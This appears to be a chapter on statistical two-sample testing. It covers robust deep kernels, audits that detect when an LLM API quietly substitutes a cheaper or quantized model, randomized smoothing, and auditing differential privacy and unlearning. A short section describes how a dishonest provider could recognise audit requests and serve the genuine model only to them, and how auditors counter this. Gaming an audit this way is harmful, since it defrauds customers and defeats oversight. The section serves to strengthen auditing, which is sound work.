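| Data | Ordinary deep kernel, clean | Altered | Adversarially trained, clean | Altered |
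|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 9% | 100% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 19% | 100% | 91% |
| Two-dimensional clusters | 100% | 13% | 100% | 19% |
| Higgs | 100% | 3% | 53% | 23% |
| High-dimensional clusters | 100% | 26% | 61% | 0% |

The defence worked very well on images and did not reduce power on clean data. On the physics data and the high-dimensional clusters, it greatly reduced power on clean data and gave little or no protection. Xu and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little training data, and that the altered samples may have made the two distributions too similar for the kernel to learn from.

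The alterations in the tests were no larger than those used in training, so the results do not show how well the kernels would handle larger ones. Adversarial training also does not guarantee a minimum power.

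## Testing which model an API is serving

Customers who use a language model through an API (application programming interface) receive only text, so they cannot see which model wrote it. The provider can cut costs by running an older or smaller model than the one advertised, or by quantizing the advertised model (storing its weights at lower numerical precision). Suppose the wildlife operator pays for a named model to write reports on his photographs and hires an auditor to check whether that model writes them.

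The auditor sends N requests, usually a few hundred because each one costs money, and gets N texts back. The null hypothesis is that the advertised model wrote all of them. In partial substitution, a dishonest provider uses a cheaper model for each request with probability ρ and the advertised model otherwise. With ρ = 10% and N = 200, the audit contains about 20 substituted texts, each of which may look normal by itself.

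The auditor also needs a reference sample. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, he can generate one on his own computer. If he is auditing a reseller of a closed model, he can collect the sample from the developer's official API.

### Comparing completions with MMD

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the audit as a two-sample test that compares the API's completions with the reference model's completions of the same prompts. The test statistic estimates MMD² using the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two completions have the same token (a word or piece of a word). The kernel is 0 for completions of different prompts.

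Suppose the reference model completes a prompt with "a wild dog" and "a wild animal", and the API returns "a large dog" and "the large canine". The two reference completions match in two positions, and the two API completions match in one. The four pairs that combine a reference completion with an API completion match in 2, 0, 1 and 0 positions, or 0.75 on average. The estimate is 2 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. The auditor gets a p-value by shuffling the completions between the samples, or by repeatedly drawing both samples from the reference model.

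This kernel is not characteristic, because it compares each position separately. If one model outputs "red wolf" or "grey fox", and another outputs "red fox" or "grey wolf", each with equal probability, the MMD between them is zero. A kernel that counts only identical completions would separate these two models, but long completions are almost never identical, so a small sample usually contains no matches.

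With 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text.) It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When the API served an entirely different model, power was 100%, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

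In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) for four of Meta's Llama models. The output of 11 endpoints differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Quantization and faulty decoding software also change the output, so these differences don't show that the providers had swapped the model. Some differences were large, though. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies audited, and its endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the results with any of the providers before publication.

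### Ranking each response among local ones

The MMD test needs several responses to the same prompt, and a provider could notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids this by sending each prompt only once, so the auditor can use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

1. Send each of 100 prompts to the API once, and generate 100 responses to each prompt locally.
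2. Score every response by its log-rank. At each position, the reference model orders all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the places that the response's tokens take in this order. A response whose four tokens came 1st, 1st, 4th and 2nd scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4 = 0.52.
3. For each prompt, compute the share of the local scores that are below the API's score, breaking ties at random.
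4. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the Cramér–von Mises test. It sorts the shares and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced values.

Each share is nearly a conformal p-value. Because each has its own reference sample, the shares are independent if the responses are. They are also close to uniform if the API serves the reference model with the same settings. The only error comes from leaving the API's response out of its own ranking, and this error is small with 100 local responses.

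Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with a budget of 100 API requests. They averaged each test's power over substitution rates from 0 to 100%.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit weights | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit weights | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit weights | 59% | 50% |
| The same three models, 8-bit weights | 5% to 13% | 4% to 16% |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 86% to 90% | 75% to 82% |

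Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit weights. On one commercial endpoint, the MMD test rejected in every run, while the rank test rejected in 19%. The endpoint dropped the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers put the space back, the MMD test rejected in 21% of runs.

### Why the null hypothesis is composite

The missing space is an example of a general problem. Honest providers serve the same model in different ways and rarely document the details.

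- The temperature T controls how random the output is. The provider divides the model's scores for the possible tokens by T before converting them to probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. Some providers also cut off the least probable tokens.
- Presence and repetition penalties make the model less likely to reuse tokens.
- A system prompt is a block of instructions that the provider adds before the customer's request.
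- Numerical precision varies, and many providers serve 8-bit weights.

Both tests respond to such choices. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models fixed and compared each model's output with and without a system prompt. They tried three prompts: a single space, a short sentence and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The MMD test rejected in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank test in 8. With only the single space, the MMD test rejected for three of the five models. In a separate scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model providers, 44% deviated from the model's official prompt format.

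These rejections are statistically correct, because the output had changed. But the auditor wants to test a broader claim, that the provider serves the advertised model in some legitimate way. This claim is a composite null hypothesis, a set containing one distribution for each permitted configuration, and someone has to decide which configurations are permitted. If the operator paid for 16-bit weights, an endpoint with 4-bit weights violates the agreement, but another customer may not mind.

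Gao and colleagues used a small composite null in their audit of Llama endpoints, permitting both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. They tested the API against each version separately and rejected the null only if both p-values were below α. If the API serves the 32-bit version, the p-value for that version is below α with probability at most α, so the probability that both are below α is also at most α. The same argument works for the 16-bit version and for any number of permitted configurations. The combined test's power is at most that of the weakest individual test. Permitting more configurations can reduce power further, because one of them is more likely to resemble the substitute model.

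### API-TAIL

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this power in *API-TAIL*, published in October by the company TokenRhythm Technologies. They observe that a temperature setting or a system prompt tends to shift all of a provider's responses together, while partial substitution adds a few that are individually strange. Their test therefore removes the common shift and counts the strange responses that are left.

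The surprisal of a token is −ln of the probability that the advertised model gives it. Its expected value at a given position is the entropy of the model's prediction there. For a whole response, the standardized surprisal is

z(T) = (sum of surprisal minus entropy over all tokens) / √(sum of the surprisal's variances),

with every quantity calculated at temperature T. If the advertised model wrote the response at that temperature, z is roughly standard normal, provided the response is long enough.

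Suppose a response has ten tokens, and at each position the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. A typical response contains two of the less likely tokens and has z = 0. A response with six has z = 3.2. At T = 2 the probabilities become 67% and 33%, and z for the same response falls to 1.8.

The audit has four steps:

1. Send N prompts to the API once each, and run the responses through a local copy of the advertised model to get its prediction at every position.
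2. Try temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01, and choose the one that brings the sum of the z scores closest to zero. This is the effective temperature.
3. Count the responses with z above 3 at that temperature.
4. Flag the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold τ.

A few substituted responses hardly affect the second step. In one set of experiments, replacing 10% of the responses raised the average effective temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57, so most of what made the substitutes unusual remained.

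To set τ, the auditor generates responses locally under each of 16 to 19 permitted configurations, which include a default system prompt and several temperatures, cutoffs, penalties and precisions. The auditor then simulates 2,000 honest audits per configuration, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and uses the largest as τ. An honest provider using any of these configurations is therefore falsely flagged at most 5% of the time, apart from simulation error.

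This protection can reduce the audit's power. If honest scores were exactly normal, an audit of 200 responses would contain 0.27 scores above 3 on average, and a threshold of τ = 1 would be enough. Suppose the provider replaces 10% of the responses and 30% of the substitutes score above 3, so that the audit contains about six such scores in total. With τ = 1, the audit would detect the substitution 99% of the time. One of the experiments used τ = 7, which would detect it only 29% of the time.

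Without fitting the temperature T, the threshold τ would be even higher. When Mei and colleagues fixed T at 1, τ had to cover every permitted temperature, and power fell to zero in three of their four settings. Choosing T by maximum likelihood also worked less well. It gives more weight to responses with a higher total variance, and under penalties or a system prompt it left more of the honest responses above 3. For long responses from one model, it raised τ from 5 to 10 and lowered power by 63 percentage points.

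### False alarms and power on real endpoints

Mei and colleagues audited two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, on 26 OpenRouter endpoints that they classified as plain and honest. These endpoints applied the requested temperature, had no documented added system prompt, and were advertised with 8-bit or 16-bit weights or with no stated precision. The researchers sent some requests for at most 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5, and others for up to 400 tokens at the provider's default settings, as an ordinary customer might.

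The table lists the highest false-alarm rate for any plain endpoint at N = 200. The substitute is either the previous Qwen release (Qwen3.6-27B) or a related Gemma model that activates only part of its network for each token.

| Advertised model and responses | Largest false-alarm rate | Power, ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% | ρ = 25% | ρ = 10%, N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 0.035 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
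| Qwen, long | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short | 0.003 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | 0.069 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 6.9% rate is above the 5% target but below the 10% limit the researchers set for real endpoints, whose configurations might not be in the pool. If audits were independent, a customer who ran the audit monthly would still have a 58% chance of falsely accusing that provider at least once in a year.

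Mei and colleagues included penalties in the pool because their earlier study had found that Qwen's developer applies a presence penalty of about 1.5. Without the five penalty configurations, the test would have flagged the developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short responses. An auditor who doesn't know about an unusual but legitimate setting has no protection against this kind of false alarm.

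API-TAIL was compared with adapted versions of the MMD test and the rank test on short responses, with all three calibrated over the same pool. Against 10% substitution, both older tests had zero power for both models. The adapted MMD test had only two API responses per prompt, but a separate check on Qwen with ten per prompt also gave zero power, even at ρ = 25%. The lack of power is due partly to the dilution described earlier, which at ρ = 10% leaves MMD² at 1% of its value under full substitution, and partly to the wide null distribution. The older tests' false-alarm rates on honest endpoints were at most 0.5%.

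API-TAIL rarely detected Qwen3.6-27B when the substitute ran on its developer's own platform and gave long responses. Power was at most 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the responses replaced. Under those conditions, power was 1.00 for the same model from another provider, which is the version in the table. Whether an audit detects a substitute can therefore depend on both the model and how the provider runs it. With 200 requests and 10% of responses replaced, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and setting.

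Ten other endpoints were not plain, and their results depended on their configuration. One is documented as adding its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones. The Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights passed, but the test flagged one Gemma endpoint with 4-bit weights, a system prompt and no temperature control in 53% of audits with long responses. Whether these flags count as false alarms depends on the null hypothesis.

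An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The auditor needs the model's weights because the scores use the probabilities of all tokens. The test's power for long Qwen responses fell from 0.69 to 0.08 when the scores used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which is what many APIs return.

The company that designed API-TAIL also ran this evaluation. Its researchers fixed the pools, thresholds and comparisons before scoring any API responses, which limits how far they could tune the method to the results. However, they simulated the substitution by mixing real responses from the cheaper model with responses they generated locally from the advertised model under default settings. When a real provider does serve the advertised model, its responses may be less regular than these local ones.

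### Testing choices of tools

AgentProv, published in September 2026, uses a model's choice of tools instead of its text. Many language models now act as agents that call external tools such as calendars or search engines, and some APIs return only the call. Models differ in which tool they prefer when several would work. A system prompt that changes a model's wording may not change these preferences.

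Wang and colleagues wrote 20 templates, each with a neutral request and several equivalent tools. One might ask the model to schedule a meeting and offer three calendar tools with different names. They give the tools descriptions of similar length and shuffle their order for every request, so that neither affects the result. The test then works as follows:

1. Send each template 50 times to the API and 50 times to the reference model, and record which tool each one calls, if any.
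2. Compute how often each model chose each tool. For one template, the reference model might choose the three calendars 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the API 40%, 40% and 20%.
3. Add up the squared differences, here 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06, over all templates. Apart from a constant, this is MMD² with a kernel that equals 1 when two calls have the same template and the same tool, and 0 otherwise.
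4. Get a p-value by shuffling the labels "API" and "reference" within each template.

With 36 open-weight models, AgentProv rejected all 630 pairs of different models and none of the 36 comparisons of a model with itself. The MMD and rank tests also rejected all 630 pairs, so AgentProv's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. In the experiment with added system prompts, it falsely rejected in one of the 15 cases, compared with 10 and 8 for the older tests. These cases come from only five models, and even if they were independent, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for AgentProv's false-alarm rate would reach 32%.

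Of nine OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven, the rank test two and the MMD test one. Nobody outside the companies knows which endpoints served the right model, so Wang and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the prompt token counts each provider reported. An unexplained surplus suggests a hidden system prompt, and five endpoints had a surplus. The MMD test rejected all five, while AgentProv rejected only one of them, which had the largest surplus (25 tokens). This is consistent with AgentProv ignoring small system prompts, but also with it missing real substitutions.

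AgentProv doesn't need the model's weights. Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's official API as the reference for nine closed models. The test distinguished all 36 pairs of models and accepted all nine when a reseller served them.

It is much less sensitive than API-TAIL to partial substitution. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, the test still rejected with 40% of requests going to the genuine model, but not with 50%. When GPT-5.4-mini stood in for GPT-5.4, it stopped rejecting at 40%. Apart from noise, the statistic fell with the square of the substitute's share, as MMD theory predicts. A provider who replaces a tenth of the responses would almost certainly pass the test.

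### Providers who recognise the audit

AgentProv sends the same 20 requests 50 times each, so a provider could spot likely audits and serve the advertised model only to them. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's choices on 48 templates. The small model passed the test on those templates (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013), so an auditor has good reason to keep some templates secret and replace them often.

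The rank test and API-TAIL use natural prompts and send each one only once, which makes the audit harder for a provider to detect. But Zhu and colleagues did not evaluate the rank test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could use a substitute model only for responses that are unlikely to look unusual. API-TAIL would also miss a substitute whose text has high probability under the advertised model.

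*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 250 requests to audit relays, companies that pass requests on to other providers. On average, the audit clearly separated honest service from full substitution for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also estimates the share of requests that go to another model.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines relays that switch models mid-conversation. The relay can leave the advertised model's earlier answers in the history, which helps hide the switch. The paper proposes another rank test, which compares the suspect response with the official model's responses to the same history. An auditor who sends only single prompts would miss this kind of substitution.

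## Guarantees from distributions that no test can separate

A difference that no test can detect is a problem for a monitor, but a system designer can use it. If added noise makes two situations almost indistinguishable, nothing computed from the noisy data can depend much on which one occurred. Designers use this fact to guarantee that an attack will not change a classifier's answer, or that a trained model reveals little about any single training example.

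### The best possible test

Suppose a lens sensor reports "clear", "hazy" or "opaque". With a clean lens the probabilities are 90%, 8% and 2%, and with a fogged lens they are 60%, 25% and 15%. The operator wants the most powerful test for fog at a given false-alarm rate. Each reading that sets off the alarm adds to both the false-alarm rate and the power, so the operator should start with the reading that adds the most power relative to the false alarms it adds. The first is "opaque", which is 7.5 times as likely with a fogged lens as with a clean one, and the next is "hazy", which is 3.1 times as likely.

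The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 generalizes this. For two known distributions P and Q with densities p and q, the most powerful test at any false-alarm rate rejects P where the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is highest. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the operator raises the alarm only for "opaque", which gives 15% power. At 10%, he also raises it for "hazy", which gives 40%. At 5%, he raises it for "opaque" and a random three-eighths of hazy readings, which gives 24%.

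The highest achievable power at each false-alarm rate forms a curve that no test can exceed. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses an equivalent curve, the trade-off function, which gives the lowest possible missed-detection rate (one minus the power) at each false-alarm rate.

For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and μ, the likelihood ratio increases with x, so the best test rejects when x is above a threshold. Its power at false-alarm rate α is

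Φ(μ − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At α = 5%, the power is 26% for μ = 1 but only 6.1% for μ = 0.1.

The curve also limits the behavior of any system that receives a draw from P or Q. Let E be something the system might do, such as answering "dog". Raising an alarm whenever E happens is a test whose false-alarm rate is the probability of E under P and whose power is the probability of E under Q. With μ = 0.1, an event with probability 5% under P therefore has probability at most 6.1% under Q, however complicated the system is.

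### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every adversarial example altered by less than a certain amount. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f predicts most often over the random noise.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact size of attack that this protects against. The argument is short if "wolf" has to win an outright majority:

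1. Let p be the probability that f answers "wolf" for a noisy copy of the photograph x. An attacker changes the photograph to x + δ, and ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.
2. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ follow normal distributions that differ only in the direction of δ. Their centres are ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations apart, so the best test between them is the one above with μ = ‖δ‖/σ.
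3. Treat any answer other than "wolf" as an alarm. Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p, so its probability for copies of x + δ is at most Φ(‖δ‖/σ − Φ⁻¹(p)).
4. This is below ½ whenever ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p), in which case "wolf" still wins.

The certified radius is therefore σΦ⁻¹(p). If f classifies 97.7% of the noisy copies as "wolf", Φ⁻¹(p) is 2, and with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.5. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so a change of length 0.5 could alter one value by half its range or 1,000 values by about 4/255 each.

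The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a neural network of any size. The radius cannot be increased without knowing more about f, because f could be a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Such a classifier behaves exactly like the best test, so an attack just beyond the radius changes its answer. The same reasoning extends to other kinds of noise. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the worst-case classifier as one that answers "wolf" only where noisy copies of the clean input are likely and noisy copies of the altered input are unlikely.

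### Estimating the certified radius

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from noisy copies of the input. They classify 100 copies to pick the most common answer, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower bound on its probability, using the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound at error level 0.001. The fresh copies serve the same purpose as data splitting. The procedure returns the answer and the radius if the lower bound is above ½, and abstains otherwise.

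Suppose all 100,000 copies get the answer "wolf". The lower bound is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at this error level, even if f answers "wolf" for every image. Certifying 4σ would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ about 24 million. Sampling error matters little when the vote is less one-sided. With 99,000 votes for "wolf", the radius is 2.29σ, compared with 2.33σ if p were known to be exactly 99%.

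Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test photographs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least r. On 500 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. (Their summary lists σ = 0.50 for the 19% figure, which must be a slip, since the largest certifiable radius with that noise is 1.9.) Larger radii need more noise, which makes photographs harder to recognise, and accuracy without any attack fell from 67% with σ = 0.25 to 44% with σ = 1.

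Later work reduced this loss by removing most of the noise before classification. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues placed a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of an ordinary classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together form f. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) refines this design, using the same diffusion model with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. Taking five votes instead of one in its procedure raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean photographs.

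Denoising does not remove the limit that the number of copies sets on the certified radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports certified accuracy on handwritten digits with σ = 0.25. At radius 0.75, accuracy was 69% for the 2019 method and 90% with a pretrained diffusion model. At radius 1.0, both were zero because 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.95 with that noise.

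These radii are small compared with common attacks. An attack that changes every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 4/255 has length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the 2019 results. The certificate does not cover fog or a rotated camera, which usually change a photograph by much more. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius.

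Computing time is another limitation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019. Predicting from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of photographs. An attacker can cause more abstentions by making changes within the certified radius that bring the vote close to a tie.

### Differential privacy as a limit on tests

The first guarantees for smoothing came from differential privacy, which applies noise to training instead of to inputs. Suppose the operator publishes a classifier trained partly on photographs that hikers sent in. A hiker may not want anyone to know that her photograph was included, since it shows where she was. A membership inference attack tests the null hypothesis that the training set did not contain a particular example. It typically uses the model's loss on that example, because models tend to fit their training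 data better than other data.

A randomized training algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible outputs,

P(M(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(S′) ∈ E) + δ.

(Here δ is a small probability, not the attacker's change to a photograph.) Let S contain the hiker's photograph and S′ leave it out, and let E be the set of trained models for which an attack concludes that the photograph was there. The definition then says that every membership test satisfies

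power ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

With δ near zero and a 1% false-alarm rate, power is at most 2.7% for ε = 1 and 55% for ε = 4. For ε = 8 the bound is far above 100%, so it offers no protection at that false-alarm rate. The bound applies even to an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, the algorithm computes how each example in a random batch would change the model, shrinks any change that exceeds a set length, sums the changes and adds Gaussian noise to the total. The limit ensures that the noise can hide any one example's contribution.

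Privacy weakens with each release. Suppose each of 100 independent noisy releases is as hard to test as two unit-variance normal distributions whose means differ by μ = 0.1. Averaging the releases cuts the noise to a tenth, so together they are as easy to test as a single pair with μ = 1. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best attack's power rises from 6.1% with one release to 26% with all 100.

A single pair (ε, δ) cannot describe this combined guarantee exactly. Dong and colleagues therefore define f-differential privacy, which requires the whole trade-off curve to stay on or above a stated curve f. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that every (ε, δ) guarantee is equivalent to one such curve, so f-differential privacy includes (ε, δ)-differential privacy as a special case. Dong and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem showing that, with suitable scaling,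 the combined curve of many slightly revealing steps approaches the curve for two normal distributions, so one number μ can summarise a long training run.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

An audit uses the same inequality to find a lower bound on ε. If a membership test has 30% power at a 1% false-alarm rate and δ is near zero, then ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.01) = ln 30, or about 3.4. Any claim of a smaller ε is false, whether the cause is a faulty proof or a bug in the code.

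That calculation ignores sampling error. To measure both rates, an auditor can fix the attack and its threshold, then train 1,000 models with a chosen example and 1,000 without it. Suppose the attack raises an alarm for 300 of the models with the example and 10 of the others. Clopper–Pearson bounds then put the power at 27.2% or more and the false-alarm rate at 1.83% or less, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. The lower bound on ε is ln(27.2/1.83), or 2.7. With 100 models of each kind and the same observed rates, it would be only 1.4. As with smoothing, the number of samples limits how high the lower bound can be. Even if the attack classified all 2,000 models correctly, the bound would be only 5.6.

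Training thousands of models is out of the question for large networks. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to audit with a single one:

1. Choose m examples, called canaries, and flip a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data.
2. Train one model on the included canaries and the rest of the data.
3. Score each canary, for example by how low the model's loss on it is.
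4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were in the training data and those with the lowest scores were not, and make no guess about the others.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, each guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The guesses are not independent, because they all come from one model, but Steinke and colleagues prove that the number of correct guesses is no more likely to be large than if the guesses were independent and each correct with that probability. A correction handles δ above zero. If 90 of 100 guesses are correct, a binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that the success probability is at least 83.6%, which gives ε ≥ 1.6.

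An audit of DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 used white-box access, so the auditor could see the model's weights throughout training. The proof guaranteed ε ≤ 4, and the audit showed ε ≥ 1.8. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by less than 5%.

### Why an audit cannot prove privacy

The true ε in that experiment lies somewhere between 1.8 and 4. More canaries might not close the gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that one-run audits give valid lower bounds but in general do not approach the true value, even with optimal guesses and unlimited canaries. They illustrate the reasons with three algorithms that have no differential privacy at all:

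- "Name and Shame" publishes one randomly chosen record. The auditor learns everything about that record and nothing about the others, so over many guesses the success rate approaches 50%.
- "All or Nothing" publishes the whole dataset with a small probability and otherwise publishes nothing. If that probability is 10%, the expected success rate is 55%, and a single run will usually reveal no problem.
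- "XOR" publishes only whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Someone who knows all the other bits can work out the last one, but an auditor who has randomized them all can do no better than chance.

An audit can therefore refute a privacy claim but cannot prove one. A low estimate may mean that the algorithm is private, or that the auditor used a weak attack, unsuitable canaries or too few runs. A smoothing certificate, by contrast, covers every change within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented, because it is derived from the best possible test. A proof of differential privacy likewise covers every membership test, but only if the code does what the proof assumes. An audit can check that assumption, so it is useful even when there is a proof.

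The XOR example is an extreme case of interference, in which the presence of one canary changes the scores of others. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) try to reduce interference with a method called IBIS. It first picks training examples that each strongly affect the model's loss on themselves but only weakly affect its loss on one another. It then adjusts these examples so that the network represents them in perpendicular directions, because two canaries in a linear model do not interfere if they are perpendicular in a suitable sense. On three standard image datasets, the resulting canaries gave higher estimates of privacy leakage than earlier designs for one-run audits and took up to 100 times less computation to produce.

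Outsiders can often see only the finished model's outputs. *UniAud* (2025) notes that such black-box audits, when done in one run, are significantly looser than white-box ones and may understate the actual risk. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) aims to audit without a dedicated training run. An auditor who did not randomize the training data has to check that the test detects membership in that data and not some other difference. For example, if all the training photographs are from summer and the comparison photographs are from winter, an attack can succeed by recognising snow.

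### Sequential audits

A fixed number of runs is wasteful if a bug is obvious and too small if it is subtle. González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, audit by betting. At each step they run the algorithm once on S and once on S′, which gives outputs X and Y, and multiply the bettor's wealth by

1 + λ(h(X) − h(Y) − τ).

Here h is an estimate of the MMD witness function learned from earlier outputs, and λ ≥ 0 is the size of the bet, small enough to keep the payoff from becoming negative. The charge τ covers the small differences that a private algorithm is allowed. González and colleagues prove that (ε, δ)-differential privacy limits the MMD between the two output distributions to

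τ = √2 × (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε)).

If the privacy claim is true, the expected payoff is at most 1, so Ville's inequality bounds the probability of ever wrongly rejecting the claim.

They tried the method on programs that publish a noisy average, some with deliberate privacy bugs. In one faulty program, the noise was correct but the average used the exact number of records, which is itself private. At a claimed ε of 0.01, the audit detected this bug in all 20 runs, after 192 samples on average. An earlier fixed-size MMD test had missed it with 500,000 samples. The audit raised no false alarms in 20 runs on each of two correct programs. But for one faulty program with Gaussian noise, the detection rate fell from 85% at ε = 0.01 to 5% at ε = 0.1.

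With white-box access to DP-SGD, every training step provides a new observation, so an audit can finish before training does. For a non-private implementation, the test rejected a claim of ε ≤ 0.01 per step after an average of 60 observations. The lower bound on ε reached 0.43 after 250 observations but only 0.59 after 2,500. MMD works poorly for larger ε because τ approaches the largest possible MMD, 1.41, which leaves the bettor little to gain even from a flagrant violation. With δ = 0, τ is 0.07 for ε = 0.1 and 1.28 for ε = 3.

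In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy*, Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues (2026) audit the whole trade-off curve instead. Following the Neyman–Pearson lemma, they build a likelihood-ratio classifier to tell outputs on S from outputs on S′, and track its two error rates as samples accumulate. If the algorithm is as private as claimed, no classifier's pair of error rates can lie below the stated curve. The audit reports a violation when the measured pair falls below the curve by more than a margin for sampling error.

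When ε was small in González and colleagues' experiments, the method of Kutta and colleagues needed only about 10% to 25% as many samples as the betting method, and it kept detecting the bugs at larger values of ε. Kutta and colleagues caution that this comparison does not show that their method is better in general. The betting method's false-alarm bound is exact, while theirs is approximate because it treats fluctuations in the error rates as a continuous random process.

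Some bugs remain hard to find. The hockey-stick test of Ribero and colleagues compares two distributions only where their density ratio exceeds e^ε. With 500 samples, it detected bugs in two noisy averages at least 97% of the time. The test was less reliable on the sparse vector technique, a method for answering many yes-or-no queries privately. It detected one of four faulty versions 79% of the time and the other three 7% to 10% of the time. With 5,000 samples, it still detected those three only 9% to 18% of the time.

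### Testing whether a model has forgotten

A hiker might also ask the operator to delete her photograph after training. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples without retraining the model from scratch. A common definition of success is that the unlearned model is statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without those examples. The parameter ε sets how much the distributions of unlearned and retrained models may differ, with ε = 0 requiring them to be identical. An auditor can produce many models of each kind and compare them with a two-sample test.

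Ribero and colleagues show that this test can reject a model that was never trained on the deleted data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, then used simple versions of four techniques to make them forget ten random images: further training on the remaining data (fine-tuning), removing weights (pruning), shrinking the weights most important to the forgotten images (synaptic dampening), and training on random labels. They also retrained models from scratch without the ten images, using half as many steps or a different batch size. The table shows how often each test rejected these models.

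| Model | Two-sample MMD, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pruning | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Synaptic dampening | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Retrained, fewer steps | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Retrained, different batch size | 100% | 40% | 0% |

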